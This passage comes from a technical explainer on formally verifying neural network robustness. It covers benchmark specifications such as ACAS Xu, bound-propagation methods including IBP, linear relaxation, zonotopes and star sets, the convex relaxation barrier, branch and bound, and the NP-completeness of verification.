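Camera movement is harder still, because near and distant objects shift by different amounts. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. Its developers record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and give the verifier these bounds. The resulting region includes every image the moving camera would record, but also many impossible ones, because the bounds allow combinations of pixel values that no single camera position would produce. The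 movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, whereas a robot's camera will move much further.

If no simple formula describes a change, developers can train a generator, a network that produces images, and place it before the classifier. In another benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' report, the generator takes a handwritten digit and eight numbers that control how far to shear it, or slant it sideways, and passes the slanted digit to the classifier. The two networks together have 792 inputs, but the original digit's 784 pixel values stay fixed, so only the eight numbers vary. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier recognises the digit for every setting of these numbers within a given range.

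The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator learned to imitate rain from a few hundred photographs of drizzle, a proof over all its settings will not cover a downpour. The team therefore has to test the generator against real images as carefully as it tests the classifier.

### Two cases without images

Specifications are much easier to write when each input has a physical meaning, as in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and takes five numbers as input, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest.

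The engineers who designed the system could state what it should do in whole regions of the input space. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues cite the third property, which says the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The first property, which Alberti and colleagues give in its original units, covers a distant and much slower aircraft. If that aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the plane's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

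The benchmark has ten of these properties, which need no photographs, labels or ε. Kaulen and colleagues check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. When researchers first tried to verify these queries, some took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query.

The aerospace company Collins Aerospace contributed a network with many more inputs. It estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from a series of sensor readings, so that airlines can replace the part when necessary and not on a fixed schedule. The three versions in the competition have 400 to 800 inputs and must satisfy three kinds of property:

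- **Robustness:** the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift steadily by 5% to 20%. If they indicate more wear, for example, the estimated life should not increase.
- **If-then:** when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a certain range too.

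The competition's robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around selected points. To check monotonicity around one of these points, a developer can record the network's estimate for the original readings, then use the verifier to determine whether any permitted shift toward more wear raises that estimate. To prove monotonicity for every possible pair of inputs, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express.

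The network comes from a joint project of Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose final report, ForMuLA, was published in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the partners used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The network's estimates were for maintenance on the ground, where an error is less immediately dangerous than in flight. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to scale to larger models. The results went into a follow-up project on approving machine learning, with partners including Airbus Protect and Numalis.

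### What the user means and what the verifier checks

The engineers wrote the ACAS Xu properties in feet and feet per second, but the networks take rescaled numbers, so someone has to convert every bound. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this difference between the user's problem and the network's numbers.

The gap also affects inputs that are not really numbers. Suppose a network receives the answer to a yes-or-no question as 1 or 0. Many specifications allow any value from 0 to 1 because this is easier to verify, but the verifier may then return a counterexample with the value 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. The team could require exactly 0 or 1, but ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations.

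If the region is larger than the user intended, the verifier may return irrelevant counterexamples, but a proof still covers the intended inputs. A region that is too small is more dangerous, because the verifier may prove the property while a real failure lies just outside the region. A team that is unsure should therefore choose the larger region and check by hand whether any counterexample could occur in practice.

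CAISAR, an open-source platform from CEA-List, reduces manual conversion. Users write a property in a language close to ordinary mathematics, and CAISAR translates it into queries for several verifiers, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN. Where a verifier's input language cannot express part of the property, CAISAR moves that part into the network. To let users state ACAS Xu properties in the original units, it builds a larger network that accepts inputs in feet and feet per second, rescales them, runs the original network and converts the scores back.

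CAISAR can also handle calculations that involve several networks. Alberti and colleagues give the example

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

where the second network receives the output of the first. CAISAR joins both networks and the additions into a single network nn₃ and asks the verifier whether nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) is always positive.

But the translation makes verification harder. In a test with one query for each of the ten ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT settled six in their usual form but only two after CAISAR added the conversion. The rest timed out. Alberti and colleagues attribute the delay to the many small operations that CAISAR inserts, since verifiers work best on large blocks of numbers. When they asked whether the outputs of two networks always stay within 0.125 of each other, no verifier reached an answer.

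The same test showed a benefit of sending one property to several tools. A Python version of the verifier Marabou reported counterexamples to three converted properties that the original networks satisfy. Because this conflicted with the other results, the researchers found an inconsistency in the tool and reported it to its developers.

### What a proof about small pixel changes is worth

Critics argue that this kind of verification solves the wrong problem. A vandal who wants a car to miss a stop sign will put a sticker on the sign, and cannot adjust each of the image's 2,700 colour values by eight steps. Weather, dirt and unusual viewing angles also change images by much more than 8/255.

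The traffic-sign benchmark supports this criticism. Its developers trained their most accurate network on German signs, and it classified 96.45% of the German test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88.17% on Belgian signs of the same classes and to 81.50% on Chinese ones. No proof about the German test images would have revealed these drops.

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues write that researchers mostly verify simple models in isolation, whereas a product also includes sensors, data processing and other software. A proof about a sign-recognition network, for example, doesn't cover an error in the program that crops the camera image to the sign.

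Supporters can reply that small changes are the only part of the problem developers can define exactly. Alberti and colleagues point out that it is often impractical or even impossible to specify in general what an image network should do, while local robustness still has a clear meaning. Fink and colleagues note that small input changes can also come from noisy sensors, environmental disturbances or errors in a model of the process, so they matter even when nobody attacks the system.

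A proof also establishes a minimum level of robustness that anyone can check. If a network sometimes fails when its inputs change by one brightness step, its developers have good reason to investigate before they test it in heavy rain. They can run the verifier on every test image at several values of ε and look first at the images that fail at the smallest value. Such an image may have a wrong label or belong to a class with too few training examples, or the network may be relying on an irrelevant detail. These findings are useful even if no attacker could produce the counterexample.

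Teams can also bring the specification closer to a real attack. To represent a sticker, they can let the pixels under it take any value and keep all the others fixed. One of the competition's benchmarks includes queries in which only selected pixels change, in some cases just one. But a 5 × 5 pixel sticker fits into a 30 × 30 image in 676 positions, so checking them all takes either 676 queries or a more complicated query that combines them.

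The critics are right that a proof for ε = 8/255 is weak evidence of safety on the road. It is much better evidence about whether the network is stable around the inputs the team has chosen, and trying to prove stability can help the team find inputs around which the network is unstable. A requirement for a real product should therefore combine pixel-wise regions with specifications for the expected changes in light, blur and position, and with ordinary tests on new photographs.

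### From sampled inputs to the whole operating domain

Even a perfect result on every test image is not a guarantee for all the images a product will encounter. A second photograph of the same stop sign, taken from slightly further left, will differ from the first by far more than eight steps along every sharp edge, so it lies outside the first photograph's region.

Adding more test images doesn't close the gaps, because covering every possible 30 × 30 colour image would take more than 10^3000 regions of this size. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but a team cannot exclude them without an exact definition of a realistic image.

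It also makes no sense to require local robustness for every input. Wherever the network's answer changes from "stop sign" to "speed limit", nearly identical inputs lie on either side of the boundary, so any network that gives more than one answer across the full range of pixel values would fail. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more realistic property, confidence-based robustness, which tolerates changes in the answer close to such a boundary. It applies to all inputs, but the verifier has to analyze two inputs at once, which is much harder than checking inputs near one known image.

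*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Collins's engineers began with properties that their bearing network should satisfy for all inputs. Existing tools could not handle these properties, so the engineers replaced them with local ones around the points in their test set. They left it to future work to determine how much this approximation misses.

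Complete coverage is more realistic for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions because the networks have only five inputs. Another benchmark in Kaulen and colleagues' report goes further by requiring verifiers to check safety conditions for every state within set limits, but its simulated control systems have only two to six state variables.

A generator can sometimes reduce an image problem to this size. In a benchmark where an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera, a generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check ranges of positions and headings without a list of test photographs, but its proof holds only for the generator's images, not for everything a real camera might see.

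## Computing bounds on a network's output over all perturbed inputs

A verifier can't check every input in a perturbation region, so it computes an enclosure, a simple set that contains every output the network can produce from the region and usually some it can't. If the margin is positive everywhere in the enclosure, it is positive for every real output, and the network is robust over the region. If the margin is negative somewhere in the enclosure, that point may not be an output the network can produce from the region, so the verifier returns "unknown".

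A tighter enclosure of the network's possible outputs leads to fewer inconclusive results but takes longer to compute. Computing the exact set of outputs is rarely feasible, because the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

The following network is small enough to compare enclosures by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

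h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The correct class always scores b, and the only other class scores h₁ + h₂, so the margin is b − h₁ − h₂. The original input is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so each coordinate can lie between −1 and 1.

If both neurons are positive, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore b − 2, and the network is robust whenever b is greater than 2. A verifier has to establish bounds like this without going through every case, because a network with 1,000 ReLUs can have up to 2^1000 cases.

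### Interval bound propagation

The enclosure that takes the least compute gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound and ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) computes it layer by layer with two rules.

For a linear layer with a table of weights W and constants c, the verifier describes the range of each input by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The ranges after the layer are:

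μ′ = Wμ + c

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the table of weights W with the minus signs removed. A minus sign flips a range but doesn't make it narrower, so every input adds to the radius.

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the input range [l, u] to get the output range [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2. Interval bound propagation (IBP) therefore gives a lower bound on the margin of b − 2 − 2 = b − 4, whereas the true minimum is b − 2. If b is 3.5, the IBP bound is −0.5 and the verifier returns "unknown", although the margin never falls below 1.5.

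The bound is too low because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1, so no input makes both equal 2. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives a simpler case. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1.

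Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. An example from Singh and colleagues shows how much this can help. Their network has the same two hidden neurons, but its scores are h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 for the correct class and 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 for the other. The first input lies between 0 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.7. IBP bounds h₁ between 0.1 and 1.3 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The correct class then scores at least 0.6 and the other at most 1.6, so the margin could be as low as −1, and Singh and colleagues conclude that IBP can't prove robustness here.

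Subtracting the formulas before bounding them instead gives a margin of 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂, which is at least 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2. This positive bound proves robustness, and it is the exact minimum. Both calculations use the same intervals for the hidden neurons, but subtracting after bounding makes the result too loose to be useful.

IBP takes only about as much compute as running the network twice, so many verifiers try it first and save slower methods for the queries it leaves open. Its bounds are usually too loose for ordinarily trained networks, but the most successful methods of certified training still use them in the training loss, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

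### Bounding a neuron with straight lines

Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Two groups developed it at about the same time, as DeepPoly and CROWN. Durand cites experiments in which the two methods give equivalent results.

The verifier first needs a range [l, u] for z, the weighted sum that enters each ReLU. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the verifier can treat the ReLU exactly. The difficult neurons are those whose range crosses zero, because the ReLU bends there and no single linear formula describes it. For these neurons, the verifier places one straight line above the ReLU and one below it:

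h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

h ≥ αz, with any α from 0 to 1

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the bend at z = 0, and its slope α is adjustable.

The verifier then works backward from the margin, a step known as backward substitution. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that reduces the margin with its upper line and each neuron that increases the margin with its lower line. It writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, collects the terms and repeats until only the inputs remain.

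In the example, both ranges are [−2, 2], so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Both neurons reduce the margin, which gives:

margin ≥ b − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = b − 2 − x₁

The second input has cancelled out. Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least b − 3.

If b is 3.5, this bound is 0.5 and the verifier proves the network robust, whereas IBP failed. If b is 2.5, linear relaxation gives −0.5 and IBP gives −1.5, so both return "unknown" even though the true minimum is 0.5. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. For instance, when both inputs are 1, h₂ is 0 but its upper line gives 1.

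The last step works the same way with more inputs. Backward substitution produces a formula a·x + d that never exceeds the margin. Its lowest value over the region is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a. The sum takes one addition per input, so it is quick to compute even for an image with thousands of inputs.

Finding l and u for the hidden neurons takes the most time. The verifier needs these bounds to draw each neuron's lines, so it usually runs a separate backward substitution for every hidden layer, and the work grows with the square of the number of layers. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes the hidden bounds from IBP and runs only the last substitution, but its final bounds are looser.

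The method also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, if the verifier can find lines above and below the curve. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, gives such lines for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan.

### Choosing the lower slope

In the b − h₁ − h₂ example, both neurons reduce the margin, so the verifier uses only their upper lines. Changing the lower slopes therefore does not change the bound.

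In Singh and colleagues' network, the margin is 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂. Because h₂ increases the margin, the verifier uses the lower line for h₂. DeepPoly and CROWN choose the slope of this line to minimize the area between it and the upper line. The slope is 0 if the range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and 1 otherwise. For h₂ the range is [−0.7, 0.5], so the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the margin is 0.2, which is its exact minimum.

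The rule can also choose badly. Suppose the first input may rise to 0.9. The range for h₂ becomes [−0.7, 0.8], and the rule switches to a slope of 1:

- **Slope 1:** the margin is at least 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂, which can be as low as −0.6.
- **Slope 0:** the margin is at least 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −0.1.
- **Slope 0.5:** the margin is at least 1.5 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.1.

A slope of 0.5 proves the network robust, and 0.1 is again the exact minimum. Neither slope that the rule allows would have proved this robustness.

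α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. It starts with the usual ones, computes the bound on the margin, and uses gradients to adjust all slopes at once to raise the bound. This resembles training, except that the network's weights stay fixed. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best result. Durand notes that the extra computation is proportional to the number of steps, and that the search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes.

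As Durand also mentions, the fixed rule can make the bound worse when the region gets smaller. In Singh and colleagues' network, when the first input ranges from 0 to 0.7 and the second from 0.1 to 0.7, the rule gives a slope of 0 and the bound is 0.1, which is a proof. If the second input's upper limit is reduced to 0.55, the rule gives a slope of 1 and the bound drops to −0.15. A team that gets a proof for one region and an "unknown" for a smaller region inside it has therefore not necessarily found a bug, and the proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one.

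### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope also records how neurons depend on each other, but the verifier computes it in a single forward pass. It writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two weighted sums are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Linear layers lose no precision because the verifier only scales and adds these formulas.

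If a neuron's range crosses zero, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term for the position between them:

h₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

h₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2

The margin is then b − 1 − e₁ − e₃/2 − e₄/2. Its lowest value is b − 3, the same as with linear relaxation. The disadvantage is that every such neuron adds a noise term that the analysis must track through every later layer.

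Neither the zonotope nor DeepPoly always gives the tighter bound. On Singh and colleagues' original region, the zonotope gives a bound of about 0.12 and DeepPoly gives 0.2. On the region where the first input may reach 0.9, the zonotope gives about 0.05, which proves robustness, while DeepPoly with its usual rule gives −0.6, which does not. Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly is often more precise in practice.

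A star set is a zonotope with extra linear constraints on the noise terms. These constraints let the verifier keep two lower lines at once, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together with the upper line they form a triangle, the tightest convex shape around the graph of a single ReLU. (A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

However, the verifier has to solve up to two linear programs (optimisation problems with linear formulas and constraints) to find a neuron's range from a star set, and it may have to do this for every neuron in the network. In the b − h₁ − h₂ example, the extra computation doesn't improve the result, because the lower lines don't affect it.

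Kaulen and colleagues describe which enclosures the tools in the 2025 verification competition used:

| Enclosure | Bound in the example | Main cost | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | b − 4 | About two runs of the network | A quick first check in many verifiers |
| Linear relaxation | b − 3 | One backward substitution per layer | α,β-CROWN |
| Zonotope | b − 3 | One more noise term per neuron that crosses zero | PyRAT, CORA |
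| Star set | b − 3 | Up to two linear programs per neuron | NNV, nnenum |

α,β-CROWN won, PyRAT and CORA came third and fourth, and NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth. The order matches the table, but it is weak evidence about the enclosures themselves. CORA and nnenum didn't enter every benchmark, and all of these tools combine their enclosures with other techniques. NNV, for example, starts with a coarse star set and computes a more precise one only if the first leaves the query open.

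The best method also depends on the network. Durand compares results for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, IBP alone certifies about 34% of the test images, and a search that splits each query into cases, which takes far more computation, raises this only to 35%. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255, IBP certifies less than 1%, CROWN-IBP about 23% and the search about 26%. A team that tried only IBP on the second network would wrongly conclude that almost nothing about it can be proved.

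### Why larger networks and regions give looser bounds

IBP loses precision even in layers without ReLUs. Durand illustrates this with a square that is repeatedly rotated by 45 degrees. IBP can represent only upright boxes, so after each rotation it encloses the tilted box in a new upright one that is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Such errors can accumulate over the many layers of a deep network.

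*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this loss of precision. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true radius of the output is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. Positive and negative products can cancel in W₂W₁, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this. Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which has a radius of 2, but IBP gives 4.

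The same formula explains the effect of layer width. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the weights are similar in size but random in sign, as they are before training. Each entry of W₂W₁ is then a sum of 100 products that mostly cancel, leaving a total about ten times the size of one product. IBP adds all 100 without cancellation, so its range is roughly ten times too wide, and each further layer of this width multiplies the error by about ten. Mao and colleagues prove that, in untrained linear networks, the ratio of the true range's size to that of IBP's range shrinks polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. However, they found that training with IBP makes the bounds much tighter.

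Linear relaxation avoids this kind of error because backward substitution multiplies the weights before it takes any absolute values. Any looseness in the bound comes from neurons whose range crosses zero. If there are none, the network is a single linear formula throughout the region and the bound is exact.

When ε is tiny, most neurons' input ranges lie entirely on one side of zero. As ε grows, more ranges cross zero, and those that already cross it get wider. The triangle around a ReLU with input range [l, u] has an area of −l·u/2, so doubling both l and u makes the area four times as large.

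If the range computed for an early layer is too wide, later ranges also become too wide, and some may appear to cross zero when the real values never do. The verifier then has to enclose a ReLU that it could have treated exactly.

A small network can be harder to verify than a large one. According to Durand, linear relaxation alone can't prove the standard properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, because those properties cover such large input regions.

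### The convex relaxation barrier

α-CROWN improves the lower lines and star sets keep two of them, so it might seem that better lines would eventually make the bounds tight. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how far this could go. They gave every ReLU its full triangle, used linear programs to find the tightest possible range for every hidden neuron, and then computed the best possible bound on the margin. No method that encloses each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input, can do better.

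The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. The table shows some of the results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver, by Tjeng and colleagues, had a limit of one hour per image. The fast method is a linear relaxation with fixed slopes.

| Training | ε | Accuracy under attack | Certified by exact solver | Certified with best triangles | Certified by fast method |
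|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

In the first row, the best triangles certify about nine percentage points more than the fast method, and the exact solver certifies another 13. More than half of the fast method's shortfall therefore remains even with the best triangles. The row for ε = 0.05 is less informative because the exact solver ran out of time on many images, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 6% to 47%.

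Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also compared the largest ε they could certify with the triangles to the smallest ε at which PGD found a counterexample. On ten MNIST images, the PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified value. Part of this gap may be due to counterexamples that PGD missed.

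Some researchers had hoped to avoid such limits by solving the dual problem, in which the verifier searches for the best penalties for violating the network's equations. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual approach has the same limits for ReLU and other common activation functions.

Durand mentions that α-CROWN sometimes gives better bounds than a linear program with triangles, which seems to contradict the barrier. α-CROWN probably does better because such programs often start from fixed, loose ranges for the hidden neurons, while it can tighten these ranges too. Salman and colleagues used the tightest ranges that triangles allow, so their limit still holds.

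The barrier matters much less for some networks than for others. In the last row of the table, the best triangles come within three percentage points of the exact result, and the fast method within four. That network's training used the same kind of bounds, so its weights adapted to them.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The b − h₁ − h₂ example shows why separate triangles aren't enough. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both weighted sums are 1, and both upper lines have a height of 1.5. Each triangle therefore allows its neuron to be 1.5, although its true value is 1, and the total of 3 again gives the bound b − 3. No choice of slopes can rule out these false values, because each is allowed when the neurons are considered one at a time.

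If the verifier looks at both neurons together, it can use the constraint that their weighted sums add up to 2x₁ and so can't both be large. The tightest joint constraint is h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, and x₁ + 1 is at most 2. This gives the exact bound b − 2, so the verifier can now prove the network robust for b = 2.5.

Singh and colleagues describe how verifiers apply this idea to larger networks by dividing a layer into small groups of neurons, which may overlap, and enclosing each group jointly. Using larger groups, or more of them, gives tighter bounds but takes longer. A layer with 100 neurons has 4,950 possible pairs and more than 160,000 groups of three, so a practical verifier has to choose the groups most likely to tighten the bounds.

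*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time but encloses the weighted sum and the ReLU in one step. In the example, the verifier can then use x₁ and x₂ individually to bound h₁, rather than only their sum. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ can't exceed 1 + x₂ and h₂ can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which is exact again, even though the verifier relaxed each neuron separately.

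The number of such constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the verifier has to select the useful ones. The paper gives a routine for selecting them and builds two verification algorithms on it. In its experiments, the faster of the two outperformed the best possible method based on separate triangles.

Semidefinite programming is a more general kind of optimisation that can account for interactions between all the neurons in a layer, but its bounds aren't always tighter. Salman and colleagues point out that triangle relaxations can give better bounds when a layer has only one neuron, and that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLU.

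α,β-CROWN combines several of these ideas. It computes fast linear bounds on a graphics card, optimises the slopes, and then adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude false combinations of neuron values. If the query is still undecided, it splits the range of a neuron at zero. In each half the ReLU is a straight line, so that neuron no longer needs an enclosure at all.

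## Splitting a query until it is proved or refuted

If a verifier cannot decide a query from its bounds, it can split the query into smaller cases and bound each one separately. If the margin is positive in every case, it is positive throughout the perturbation region.

In the network with the margin b − h₁ − h₂, the true minimum for b = 2.5 is 0.5, but linear relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.5. The verifier can split on the sign of x₁ + x₂, the weighted sum that enters the first neuron. If this sum is at most zero, h₁ is exactly 0. If it is at least zero, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, so in both cases only h₂ still needs its upper line.

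| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | Split |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | Split |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | Proved |

In the third row, the bound stays at −0.5 because the upper line for h₂ is still too high at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes that line too. The verifier has then bounded five problems and proved the network robust.

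### Branch and bound, step by step

This method is known as branch and bound. A typical verifier runs it as follows:

1. Attack the network, for example with PGD. If the attack finds a counterexample, the query is refuted and the search ends.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the query is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron or an input and split the problem in two.
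4. Bound both subproblems, discard any with a positive bound, and put the others on a list.
5. Take problems from the list and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The query is proved when the list is empty. For a ReLU network, the search must eventually end because there are finitely many neurons to split. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is a single linear formula, and a linear program can find its exact minimum.

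Verifiers usually split inputs when a network has few of them, as in the five-input ACAS Xu networks, and split neurons when it has many inputs. Halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2^3072 subproblems.

The choice of split matters even in the small example. If the verifier divides the range of x₁ at 0, it proves the lower half at once and can prove the rest with one more split at 0.5. If it divides the range of x₂ at 0 instead, both halves stay undecided, with a bound of about −0.17. Trying every split would take too long in a large network, so verifiers estimate which one would improve the bound most. A bad estimate slows verification but can't make the proof wrong.

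### Why some queries may always take too long

Each split can double the number of open subproblems. With 30 undecided neurons, whose input ranges cross zero, a verifier may face more than a billion final cases. A cleverer method can often avoid most of them, but probably not always.

Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given conditions on the input and output. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A polynomial-time method for one of them would solve them all, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

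Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The argument turns a logical formula into a network. Take the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 if any of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes the first bracket. The network computes the second bracket in the same way and adds the two results. Its output is 2 exactly when the formula is true. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 2 can therefore decide whether any choice of A, B and C makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem.

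The inputs of a real network can also take values between 0 and 1, and these can cheat. The formula "A and not A" can never be true, but if each half is written as a bracket with three copies of the same term, A = 0.5 makes both brackets equal 1. The network therefore needs an extra output for each input x:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so the query can require it to be zero. Katz and colleagues' original check accepted every value between 0 and 1, an error they corrected in a later edition.

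Sälzer and Lange also had to show that a computer can check a solution quickly. They used a list of which ReLUs are active, which a linear program can check in polynomial time. They didn't use the counterexample itself because nobody had shown that its numbers could always be written with reasonably few digits. Being able to check these lists quickly also makes the problem easy for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs.

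These results concern the search for a counterexample. For the complementary task of proving that none exists, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness problems are co-NP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in co-NP.

The problem stays hard even when the network's design is simple. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and their expanded paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use only ReLUs. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-complete for deep networks with a single input and four neurons per layer. They store all the formula's truth values in the digits of one number. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and the cases of two and three neurons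 remain open.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. No complete verifier is likely to finish every query in polynomial time, so a service can't guarantee a verdict on every query by a fixed date. Hardness doesn't predict how long a particular network will take to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of 100 networks built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and according to Ladner and colleagues, four verifiers solved all 100.

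How hard a network is to verify often depends more on its number of undecided neurons than on the function it computes. ReLUSplitter, another benchmark in the same competition, rewrites an existing network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although its robustness hasn't changed.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

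Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that combines a search through logical cases with a method for solving equations and inequalities. It first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables and finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If a ReLU then has, say, an input of −1 and an output of 2, Reluplex corrects one of the values and solves again. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail.

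Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They gave each undecided neuron a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, the constraints are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

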